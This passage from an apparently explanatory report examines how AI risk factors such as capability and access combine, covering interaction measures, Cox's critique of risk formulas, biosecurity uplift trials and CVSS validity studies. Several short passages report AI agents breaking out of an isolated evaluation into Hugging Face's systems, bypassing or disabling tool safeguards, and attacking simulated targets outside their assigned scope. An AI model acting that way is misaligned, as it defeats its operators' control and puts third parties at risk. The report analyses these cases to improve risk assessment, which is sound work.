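High capability alone raises the risk from 1 to 2, and wide access alone raises it from 1 to 3. For a capable system that everyone can use, adding these increases to the baseline gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while multiplying the baseline by the two ratios gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, which is the value in the table. Capability and access therefore interact when risks are compared by difference, because capability adds 1 when access is narrow and 3 when it is wide, but not when they are compared by ratio, because capability doubles the risk in both columns.

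The two comparisons can also give opposite results. If the last value were 5, the combined risk would be higher than the additive prediction and lower than the multiplicative one. For relative risks *a* and *b*, these predictions are *a* + *b* − 1 and *ab*, which differ by (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1). The difference is zero only if one of the factors has no effect alone, so two factors that each have an effect alone must interact on at least one of the scales.

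Epidemiologists have the same problem with pairs of risk factors for disease. They measure the departure from addition with the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), which *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* defines as

RERI = risk with both − risk with the first alone − risk with the second alone + 1

where each risk is relative to the risk with neither. In the example, RERI is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. A positive value means that the factors do more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that they do less. Multiplying RERI by the background risk gives the absolute risk due to the interaction. With a background of 1 attack a year per 100 hospitals, that is 2 extra attacks per 100 hospitals, but with a background of 1 in a million it is only 2 in a million.

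*Interaction Effects of Maternal Sexually Transmitted Infections with Prenatal Care Utilization Status* uses both RERI and its counterpart for ratios, which divides the relative risk with both factors by the product of the two separate relative risks. Here the result is 6 ÷ (2 × 3) = 1, which means there is no interaction on the ratio scale.

### Component causes

The choice of scale doesn't determine whether any attack needed both factors. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in 1976 that addresses this question. In his model, a disease occurs only when every component cause in at least one sufficient set is present.

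One set of conditions for an attack on a hospital might include a capable AI system, a way to use it, a motivated attacker and an unpatched server. Another might include a skilled attacker and the same unpatched server, but no AI system. Taking away the attacker's access to AI would block only the first set, while patching the server would block both.

A positive RERI can show that some attacks need both factors. Suppose attackers target 1,000 hospitals and the background risk is 1%, so they succeed against 10 hospitals with neither factor. They succeed against 20 with high capability alone, 30 with wide access alone and 60 with both. If neither factor ever prevents an attack, the 10 background hospitals are among both the 20 and the 30, so at most 40 different hospitals (20 + 30 − 10) can fall without both factors. At least 20 of the 60 therefore fall only when both are present. This minimum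 of 20 in 1,000 equals the RERI, which is 2 here, times the background risk.

The assumption that neither factor prevents attacks is doubtful for AI, because the same system can find flaws both for attackers and for the people who patch servers. A RERI of zero also doesn't rule out hospitals that would be successfully attacked only if both factors were present. Hospitals where either factor alone would be enough lower RERI and can cancel them out.

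### Which scale to use for a decision

Suppose two countries each have a background of 10 attacks a year and one widely available AI system, which is weak in the first country and capable in the second. A regulator can vet users in only one country. According to the table, vetting would cut attacks from 30 to 10 in the first country and from 60 to 20 in the second. Both are cuts of two thirds, but vetting in the second country would prevent 40 attacks a year rather than 20.

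A decision about how much harm to prevent therefore depends on differences. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* reports the same argument from public health, where additive interaction may be the more useful guide to an intervention's importance. The assessor can still use a multiplicative rule if it describes the risks better, as it does in this example, by calculating the number of attacks with and without vetting and then subtracting.

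### Interaction and dependence

Factors are dependent when the value of one changes with the value of another, and they interact when the effect of one on the risk changes with the value of another. Either can occur without the other. If a developer assigns user access by lottery, access doesn't depend on capability, but the two can still interact in producing harm. A wider release might increase both fraud and data theft, which makes the two losses dependent, but they don't interact if an extra dollar of fraud adds one dollar to the total however much data theft there is.

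An assessor who multiplies risk factors can get the wrong answer by overlooking that a change in one factor can change another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to misuse a system and 1% succeed, and that a new version raises the success rate to 2%. If the assessor assumes that the number of people stays the same, they will expect successes to rise from 1 to 2. But if the better odds also attract another 50 people, there will be 3. The assessor was right to multiply, but should have used 150 people instead of 100.

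### Cox's critique

Cox, the risk analyst who criticised risk matrices, made a similar complaint about the formula the US government used to help distribute counter-terrorism money. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he argued that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, that the risks it produces can't simply be added together across targets, that its scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget, and that its terms are subjective and ambiguous.

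Correlation is a problem because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For example, two invented AI services each have equal numbers of quiet and busy months. When misuse attempts rise, the first service adds reviewers, while the second has a fixed team that falls behind.

| Service (invented) | Quiet month | Busy month | Average attempts × average success rate | True monthly average |
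|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 attempts, 30% succeed | 30 attempts, 10% succeed | 20 × 20% = 4 | 3 |
| Second | 10 attempts, 10% succeed | 26 attempts, 30% succeed | 18 × 20% = 3.6 | 4.4 |

The formula ranks the first service as riskier, but the second has almost 50% more successful attempts. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that such reversals disprove the claim that the formula is useful for allocating defences.

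That seems too strong. One example disproves the claim that the formula always ranks targets correctly, but a formula can be useful even if it sometimes ranks them wrongly. The product also remains correct if the assessor estimates each term conditionally on the ones before it, or calculates the product separately for quiet and busy months. Cox's objection applies when assessors estimate the terms separately and multiply the averages, which is how most risk scores work.

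#### Attackers who respond

His other main objection is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can adapt to a risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He picks the third, which makes the ranking wrong, since the attacks it rated most likely now have no chance of happening.

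Their main example works even if the defender's estimates stay secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000.

If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, and light protection against both saves 480,000. If he can first find out whether B would work, he will choose B 60% of the time and A otherwise. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both now saves 576,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula leaves out.

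If the attacker can research both plans, he attacks only when one of them will work, which is 72% of the time. Without research, he always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Research therefore raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. In terms of expected deaths, Brown and Cox are wrong to describe this as the case with the lowest risk to the defender. They describe it that way because it is the only case in which there may be no attack.

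An assessor who noticed only the fall in attempts would multiply 72% by the old success rate of 60%, get 43%, and conclude that the danger had fallen. A capable AI system might help with this kind of research by letting someone test a plan before committing to it. If so, fewer recorded attempts would be poor evidence that misuse had become less dangerous.

Cox recommends a two-level model instead, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result. The method requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. Ezell, who had defended the formula, said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. They suggested choosing a defence that works tolerably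 well whatever the attacker knows, so that the defender doesn't have to guess.

### Dependence in AI misuse

#### Better systems may attract more attempts

A score can include the extra attempts that a higher chance of success attracts. If attempts rise with the square root of the success rate, for example, a system that makes success four times as likely will also double the number of attempts, so successful attacks will rise eightfold. A multiplicative score would need to raise capability to the power of 1.5 to account for this.

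Nobody has measured the right power, and the doubled attempt rate for graduates in GovAI's model was a judgement. The effect could also be negative for some people, if a system's reputation for monitoring deters them.

#### Restricting users changes who remains

Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a system, but not at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 10 experts want to misuse a system. Each novice has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and each expert has a 10% chance, so if everyone has access, each group accounts for one expected success. Vetting then lets through 10 of the novices and 5 of the experts.

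The number of would-be misusers falls by nearly 99%, from 1,010 to 15. Expected successes fall by only about 75%, from 2 to 0.51, because the average success rate rises from 0.2% to 3.4%.

Vetting looks better if we measure uplift, the number of successes the system adds. Suppose the experts would have succeeded 8% of the time without the system and the novices never would. With open access, the system adds 1 success by novices and 0.2 by experts. After vetting, it adds 0.01 by novices and 0.1 by experts. The uplift falls by about 91%, because the people who get through are the ones who needed the system least.

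#### A capable agent may gain access nobody gave it

Risk scores usually treat access as the operator's decision, but an AI agent that is good at hacking may be able to extend its own permissions. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July in which the agents were supposed to be isolated.

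Write *g* for the access that the operator grants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *q* for the chance that the agent gains the rest. The expected access is

1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*)

This is noisy-OR, which fits because a grant and a break-in are alternative routes to the same permissions. With invented values of 0.1 for *g* and 0.2 for *q*, expected access is 0.28. If capability is 0.9, the product of capability and access is 0.25, compared with 0.09 if only granted access counted. With no granted access, the product is still 0.18. Because *q* rises with capability, greater capability raises both terms of the product.

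More capable agents can also undermine access restrictions without a break-in. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may be able to reproduce some functions of a restricted biological tool from published papers and open-source software. It also cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. If so, an access score for the restricted tool would overstate the restriction's effect, and the error would grow as agents improve.

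### What forecasters expect

The larger survey that GovAI used for comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, also covered safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if proprietary models also had safeguards against jailbreaking and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA were legally required to screen customers and orders.

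The institute asked about the two measures only in scenarios where AI had already improved non-experts' abilities, so there is no forecast of the risk with the measures but without the improvement. The forecasts still imply that capability and the measures interact, if effects are compared as differences in risk. The measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points at the higher capability, which is more than the entire baseline risk of 0.3%.

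On a ratio scale, whether there is an interaction depends on the missing figure, the baseline risk with the measures in place. The measures cut the higher risk by 68%. If they would also cut the baseline risk by 68%, from 0.3% to about 0.1%, there is no interaction. If they would leave it at 0.3%, perhaps because most of that risk has nothing to do with AI, the interaction is large.

The baseline is an imperfect reference point because it is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already allows for some chance of capable AI and of safeguards. The medians may also come from different people. Neither problem seems large enough to close the gap between 0.3 and 0.85. The 0.4% figure covers both measures together, so it doesn't separate the effect of what AI companies do from the effect of screening DNA orders.

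When a condition is met, forecasters may not change their estimates as much as they had said they would. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. When the institute later surveyed another panel about a similar kind of outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second may have had good reasons for its lower figure, but nothing in its results suggests that forecasters raised their estimates fivefold once the condition was met.

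### A trial in a real laboratory

The best experimental evidence on access comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the laboratory trial of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe. The researchers gave novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have the internet without AI and 77 to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

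The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

These results don't rule out a large effect. GovAI's first threshold was 10 extra successes per 100 graduates. The observed difference was slightly negative, but applying the top of the interval to the 6.6% rate gives nearly 11 extra successes per 100 people. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

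Results on individual tasks show more about how AI help combines with everything else an attacker needs. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant (80% compared with 63%). People in the AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants with AI did no better at requesting the right materials.

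This pattern would fit Rothman's component causes if AI supplied one component and left others missing. Of the 42 people in the internet group who grew cells, 5 (12%) went on to complete all the core tasks. At the same rate, about 6 of the 53 people who grew cells in the AI group would have finished. A real improvement of 13 or 14 percentage points on one task would then have produced about one extra completion, too few to notice.

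Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI on the cell task depended on a person's reasoning ability, previous biology experience or previous use of AI. They found no significant interactions. This is weak evidence that such interactions don't exist, because everyone in the trial was a novice. The trial can't show whether AI would help a trained virologist more than a novice, which an assessor would need to know when restrictions leave mainly experts with access.

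The trial also cannot show how safeguards change the effect, because it compared having no AI with having models that had no safety classifiers enabled. It provided the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

#### A different result on computers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues had novices answer questions and solve biological problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which AI made novices about four times as accurate. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests where the two could be compared. The models dated from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial.

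AI may well help a lot with computer work and little with laboratory work, but the two studies cannot be read as one experiment showing this, because they also differ in participants, scoring and safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched classifiers off in the laboratory study, while almost 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards. Comparing the two results by safeguards alone would suggest that AI helps far more with safeguards on, which is implausible. Estimating an interaction requires results for every combination of factors from the same experiment, or from experiments that differ only in the factors of interest.

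Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. A capability score from testing a model alone may therefore overstate what a novice can get from it, at least until novices learn to use it better or agents need less input from them.

#### How the trial changed forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the laboratory results before they came out. The median prediction was that 12% of people would finish without AI and 27% with it. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

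The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak given different results from a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold rise in the success rate, from 5% to 25%, therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk.

These three points lie close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% when no novice succeeds and rises by 0.02 points for each extra percentage point of success. One explanation is that the forecasters assumed a fixed risk from other sources, including laboratory accidents under the survey's definition, plus a risk from novices proportional to their skill. If they had expected greater skill to attract many more attempts, the risk should have risen noticeably faster at higher success rates. It rises only slightly faster, which rounding could explain. Medians can hide such a pattern in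 individual answers, though, and none of the forecasters has seen how would-be attackers respond to better AI.

### AI agents with biological tools

Specialised biological tools usually require expertise to run, and general-purpose AI agents may be able to supply it. The Frontier Model Forum, drawing on discussions with experts, argues that the combination may create risks "that neither technology presents to the same degree in isolation". Agents could lower the skill needed to use existing tools and help experts do things that neither agents nor experts could do before.

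That claim could be true even if the separate effects simply added together. In the table at the start of this section, addition would give a combined risk of 4, which is more than either factor presents alone. The combination shows an interaction by differences only if its effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The first of the Forum's two mechanisms would probably meet that condition. If a novice can't run a tool, and an agent without the tool can't do the same work, the risk from each alone is near the background level and nearly all the increase comes from having both.

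In a study for RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the first steps of such a combination. They asked seven AI models to choose tools for given functions, and many scored close to 80%. Every model scored lower when the questions described a realistic design problem. Refusals caused some of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

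The researchers then had agents operate two tools. The agents could do it, but most couldn't every time, and success depended on the protein. To imitate users with more knowledge, the researchers put increasing amounts of biological detail into the instructions. The extra detail helped on only some tasks, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. These results don't fit a rule in which user skill always multiplies an agent's capability by the same amount.

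The tests show that an agent can supply some of the skill a tool requires. They don't measure how much more a novice could achieve with an agent and a tool than with either one alone. Measuring this would take four groups of novices: one with neither, one with the agent, one with the tool and one with both.

### Tests with safeguards off

The same gap appears in government tests of AI models for cyber risk. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

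As in Anthropic's cyber tests, switching safeguards off shows what the models themselves can do. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% matters to anyone who relies on an agent staying within its permissions. But if both figures describe models without safeguards, they are consistent with very different results for the same models with safeguards on.

| | Safeguards off | On, if they remove 90% of attacks (invented) | On, if they remove 5.3 points (invented) |
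|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 2.9% | 23.9% |

In the first invented case, safeguards cut both models' rates by the same proportion, so capability and safeguards interact strongly when measured by differences but not when measured by ratios. This would support multiplying capability by a safeguard factor. In the second, safeguards remove the same number of percentage points from each rate, so the interaction appears in ratios but not in differences, which would support subtracting a fixed amount. Astra might also be good enough to get round safeguards that stop Sol completely, in which case the value of the safeguards would depend on the model. To tell these cases apart, AISI would also have to run both models with the classifiers on.

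## How composition rules are tested

Running both OpenAI models with the classifiers on and off would test a composition rule directly, by comparing the formula's prediction with what happens when two factors change together. Most published tests of risk scores ask something easier. Five questions need separate answers:

- Do different raters choose the same inputs?
- Does the ranking survive other weights and formulas?
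- Does the rule agree with experts who compare whole cases?
- Does the score predict what happens?
- Do people who use the score make better decisions?

A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if every assessor gave every AI system 3 out of 5, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would predict nothing. Most of the evidence comes from software security, where people have used shared scoring systems for about twenty years and there are many attacks to check the scores against.

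### Agreement between raters

The usual method is to have several people rate the same case independently and calculate how far their answers agree. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of CVSS version 3.1. In the winter of 2020–21, 196 people who used CVSS at work each rated four software flaws. The study focused on three inputs that experienced users had called troublesome.

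Agreement between raters was measured with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of their ratings with the spread expected if they had answered at random. A value of 0 means agreement no better than random, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Input | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five different flaws | Unchanged (about 60%) | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required (58%) | 0.02 |
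| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required (76%) | 0.25 |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local (about 60%) | 0.21 |
| Attack vector | Google Chrome | Network (about 70%) | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Intercepted connection | Network (about 60%) | 0.75 |

Scope is whether an attack affects components beyond the vulnerable one. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs in every visitor's browser. Raters disagreed about whether visiting the page counts as user interaction, although it does in the official examples.

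The answers in the last row were about as divided as those in the other rows, although its agreement score looks reassuring. Finn's coefficient treats the options as equally spaced points on a line, so a split between "network" and "adjacent network", which are one step apart, counts as a smaller disagreement than a split between "network" and "local", which are two steps apart. Even the measure of agreement therefore assumes distances that an ordinal scale doesn't have.

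These disagreements can change the score the formula produces and the severity rating. For example, a cross-site scripting flaw might be easy to exploit over a network without privileges and cause low losses of confidentiality and integrity. With the official answers on user interaction and scope, it scores 6.1, which is Medium. The other three combinations of answers give 5.4, 6.5 and 7.2, and the last raises the rating to High.

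Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them re-rated two of the flaws they had originally rated, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

Raters' experience made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Those who consulted the CVSS documents while rating did better, but all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. Wunder and colleagues attributed the inconsistency mainly to the inputs and their documentation.

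One participant deliberately chose the wrong attack vector to bring the score down to Low, because the correct inputs gave a result that seemed too high. If raters often adjust the inputs to get the score they want, a study of the formula is partly measuring their intuitions.

Disagreement between raters also limits every later test. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a single rater's score can't be expected to have a correlation above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with any outcome. A weak result may therefore reflect noisy inputs rather than a bad formula.

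AI models that grade other models' answers can agree closely with each other. In Emmerson and colleagues' public dashboard for systemic risk, two AI judges had a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.83 across 12,039 responses. Two people had a kappa of 0.82 on a sample of 95. For manipulation, one of the AI judges reached only 0.66 against the human raters. The other refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses, which is a problem if those tend to be the worst. These figures measure agreement about whether a response was safe, which is a narrower judgement than how likely someone is to misuse a system.

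### Inputs that hardly vary

Raters can also agree because an input takes the same value in almost every case. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) checked for this by scoring 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, under DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. SSVC is a decision tree that outputs an instruction such as "scheduled" or "immediate" instead of a number.

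The researchers used three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity) to generate the ratings, averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. For numerical ratings, they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every case falls in the same category.

Many inputs barely varied between attacks. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9, and varied by less than 10% in five of the seven types. SSVC gave 53 attacks the same exploitation rating because each had a published demonstration.

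Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the older schemes are inadequate for attacks on language models. Their case is good for the attack vector, which can't help rank attacks when nearly all of them come over a network. It is weaker for the other inputs. The researchers collected many of the attacks from research papers, which usually include a demonstration, so the input for whether an attack has been demonstrated should vary little. Averaging three ratings and rounding the result also removes variation. And some attacks may be about equally bad, in which case similar scores would be correct.

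The check on the AI raters was also limited. It covered nine known software flaws. The AI ratings matched the official CVSS inputs exactly for seven of them, but matched the SSVC inputs for only one. The official ratings were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

The study tests inputs and not formulas, but its published ratings allow a small test of a formula. DREAD averages its five ratings. For the 24 entries on model extraction, model inference and poisoning, multiplying the five ratings instead never reverses a pair. It only separates some ties, because the ratings all lie in a narrow range, between 4 and 9. (Two of the published averages are wrong. One attack scored as 6.4 should score 7.0, which moves it from Medium to High, so an arithmetic slip did more here than the choice between adding and multiplying.)

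### Changing the weights and the formula

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a ranking depends on choices that the designer could reasonably have made differently. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), recommends varying the inputs, scales, weights and aggregation formula together many times and recording the range of ranks that each case receives. The analyst can then work out which choice caused most of the variation in ranks.

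Of the three invented systems from the first section, A has high capability and little user access, C has low capability and a lot of user access, and B has 0.5 on everything. The table gives the share of possible weights under which each system comes first, if every set of weights is equally likely.

| Formula | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 59% | 9% | 32% |
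| Weighted geometric mean | 34% | 51% | 15% |

B almost never wins under the average but wins half the time under the geometric mean. A designer who tested a thousand sets of weights but always used the average would probably conclude that B was safe to ignore.

Rankings from real data can be much less sensitive to the choice of scoring rule. On the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, switching the 18 models from average to worst-case scores lowers every score but reverses the order of only 5 of the 153 pairs. Models move about half a place on average, and none moves more than two. The choice therefore matters little to a user who wants a ranking, but it does matter to one who wants to know whether a model passes a fixed level.

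In this dataset, the choice of tests affects rankings more than the formula does. Qwen 3.7 Flash ranks 5th of 18 on reworded requests, 13th on simulated work settings, and 13th overall when the two kinds of test are averaged. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the final formula would not show the effect of test choice.

A ranking that stays the same under several formulas may still be wrong. The formulas can produce the same ranking because the cases are easy to rank, as with the DREAD ratings, or because they all leave out the same factor. Sensitivity analysis identifies the cases whose rank depends on the choice of formula, and an assessor can then look for evidence about those cases.

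### Comparisons by experts

People often find it easier to say which of two cases is worse than to score either one. A designer can collect many such comparisons and check how often the formula ranks the cases the same way.

FIRST built the scoring rule for CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, from expert comparisons. According to the specification, the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of inputs into 270 groups. Experts compared combinations representing the groups, and the designers used their answers to rank all 270. The designers then used further expert opinion to set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical. The resulting lookup table, with small adjustments within each group, replaced the formulas of version 3.1.

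This removes the arbitrary constants, but agreement with those experts is then a poor test, because the designers fitted the table to their answers. A fair test would use comparisons the designers had set aside, or experts who took no part. The 270 groups form 36,315 possible pairs, so the designers also have to infer much of the order. If the experts share a mistaken view of what attackers do, the table will reproduce it.

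#### What an ordering can rule out

Comparisons can sometimes rule out a whole family of formulas. Conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964, gives conditions that an ordering must meet for an additive formula to fit it. An additive formula fits if points can be assigned to each level of capability and user access so that their sums produce the ordering. Any points are allowed, so the assessor doesn't have to assume any spacing between levels.

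One condition for an additive formula is that user access can't change which of two capability levels is rated riskier. An additive formula therefore can't match the ratings of an expert who considers a more capable model safer inside a company, because it makes fewer mistakes, but more dangerous in public.

A less obvious condition is called double cancellation. Suppose an expert ranks nine invented systems from 1 (least risky) to 9 (most risky):

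| | Ten staff | Vetted users | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium capability | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| High capability | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Every row and column rises, so nothing looks wrong. Now write *f* for the points from capability and *g* for the points from user access. The expert ranks the low-capability system with vetted users above the medium one with ten staff, and the medium public system above the high one with vetted users. An additive formula must therefore satisfy

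*f*(low) + *g*(vetted) > *f*(medium) + *g*(staff)

*f*(medium) + *g*(public) > *f*(high) + *g*(vetted)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

*f*(low) + *g*(public) > *f*(high) + *g*(staff)

But the expert ranks the low-capability public system 4th and the highly capable staff-only system 6th. No choice of points can fit those three judgements, which rules out the additive form.

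The same judgements also rule out a product of positive values, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Noisy-OR also becomes a sum if the assessor takes the logarithm of 1 minus the score. **Orderings alone therefore can't be used to choose between adding and multiplying** when the designer is free to set the spacing of the levels. Choosing between them requires outcomes, or judgements about how many times riskier one case is than another.

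A few questions about systems that nobody can use can reveal more about which rule fits than hundreds of questions about ordinary systems. If experts say that capability makes no difference when nobody can use the system, but does when the public can, no additive formula fits, because it would give a rise in capability the same effect at every level of access. The minimum rule fails for a similar reason, since a rise in capability counts only while capability is the lowest factor.

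Experts make slips. If CVSS users change 43% of their severity ratings within nine months, one violation from one person is weak evidence against a composition rule. The assessor needs to repeat the comparisons and check whether violations are more common than slips alone would produce.

### An experiment with two factors

The most direct way to test a composition rule is to vary the factors deliberately and count the outcomes. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI agent many times in a sealed simulation, using either a weaker or a stronger model (capability) and giving it either basic tools only or broad permissions (system access). The laboratory records how often the agent copies data it is not permitted to copy. This event is a harm proxy, meaning that it stands in for the real harm.

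In an invented example, the proxy occurs in 5% of runs with the weaker model and basic tools, 10% when only the stronger model is introduced, and 15% when only broad permissions are introduced. Adding both increases to the baseline gives a prediction of 5 + 5 + 10 = 20% for the two changes together, while multiplying the baseline by both ratios gives 5% × 2 × 3 = 30%.

The usual standard for telling these apart is a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To meet that standard, the laboratory would need about 140 runs with both factors present if it knew the other three rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate all four, which takes far more runs.

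| Situation | Runs in each of the four cells | Total |
|---|---|---|
| True joint rate is 30%, laboratory tests addition | About 345 | About 1,400 |
| True joint rate is 20%, laboratory tests multiplication | About 1,740 | About 7,000 |

Rejecting multiplication takes five times as many runs because its prediction, 10% × 15% ÷ 5%, divides by the rate from the cell with neither factor, which is the smallest and least certain. In 345 runs, a 5% rate produces about 17 events. Chance could easily reduce that to 13, which would lower the estimated rate to 3.8% and raise the calculated prediction from 30% to 40%. A laboratory with a fixed budget should therefore put extra runs into that cell.

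Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent either. If the laboratory uses 20 runs per scenario and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 2.9 times as many runs, or about 400 instead of 140.

The joint rate might also come out at 25%, halfway between the two predictions. In that case, the laboratory should report the estimate and its range instead of choosing between the predictions. Testing three or four levels of each factor would be better than testing two, because a rule can fit well at middle levels and badly near zero.

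This kind of experiment costs less than a laboratory trial on people, and it can include dangerous combinations because nothing leaves the simulation. Its weakness is that simulated misuse is only a proxy for real misuse. For example, a rule that predicts simulated data theft may not predict real theft, where the attacker also needs a buyer and a way to avoid arrest.

### Predicting real attacks

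CVSS measures the severity of a flaw. FIRST says that nobody should use it as a measure of risk, but many organisations do. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) tests how well version 2 of CVSS predicts attacks, using 49,599 flaws in the US government's public database. The outcome for each flaw is whether the security company Symantec had recorded attackers using it.

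The table below comes from their counts. Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that a policy would fix. Efficiency is the share of the fixed flaws that attackers used.

| Policy | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix scores of 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 48% | 8.7% |
| Fix scores of 6 or more | 27,884 | 1,005 | 79% | 3.6% |
| Fix everything | 49,599 | 1,277 | 100% | 2.6% |

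The score carries some information, since attackers exploited flaws scoring 6 or more almost three times as often as the rest. But more than half of the unexploited flaws also scored medium or high.

Raw counts can mislead because Symantec may not see attacks on old or rare software. The researchers therefore used the case-control method that linked smoking to lung cancer. They compared exploited flaws (the cases) with randomly drawn flaws that had similar characteristics (the controls), and measured how strongly a high score was associated with exploitation. Choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone gave an expected risk reduction of about 3%. Also considering whether a demonstration exploit existed, or whether an exploit was for sale on the black market, could raise the reduction to as much as 60%. Allodi and Massacci (2014) published the method in journal form as *Comparing vulnerability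 severity and exploits using case-control studies*.

A case-control study suits rare events because researchers start from existing cases instead of waiting for new ones. It can't include cases that nobody recorded, and Symantec's data leave out attacks by skilled individuals on particular companies.

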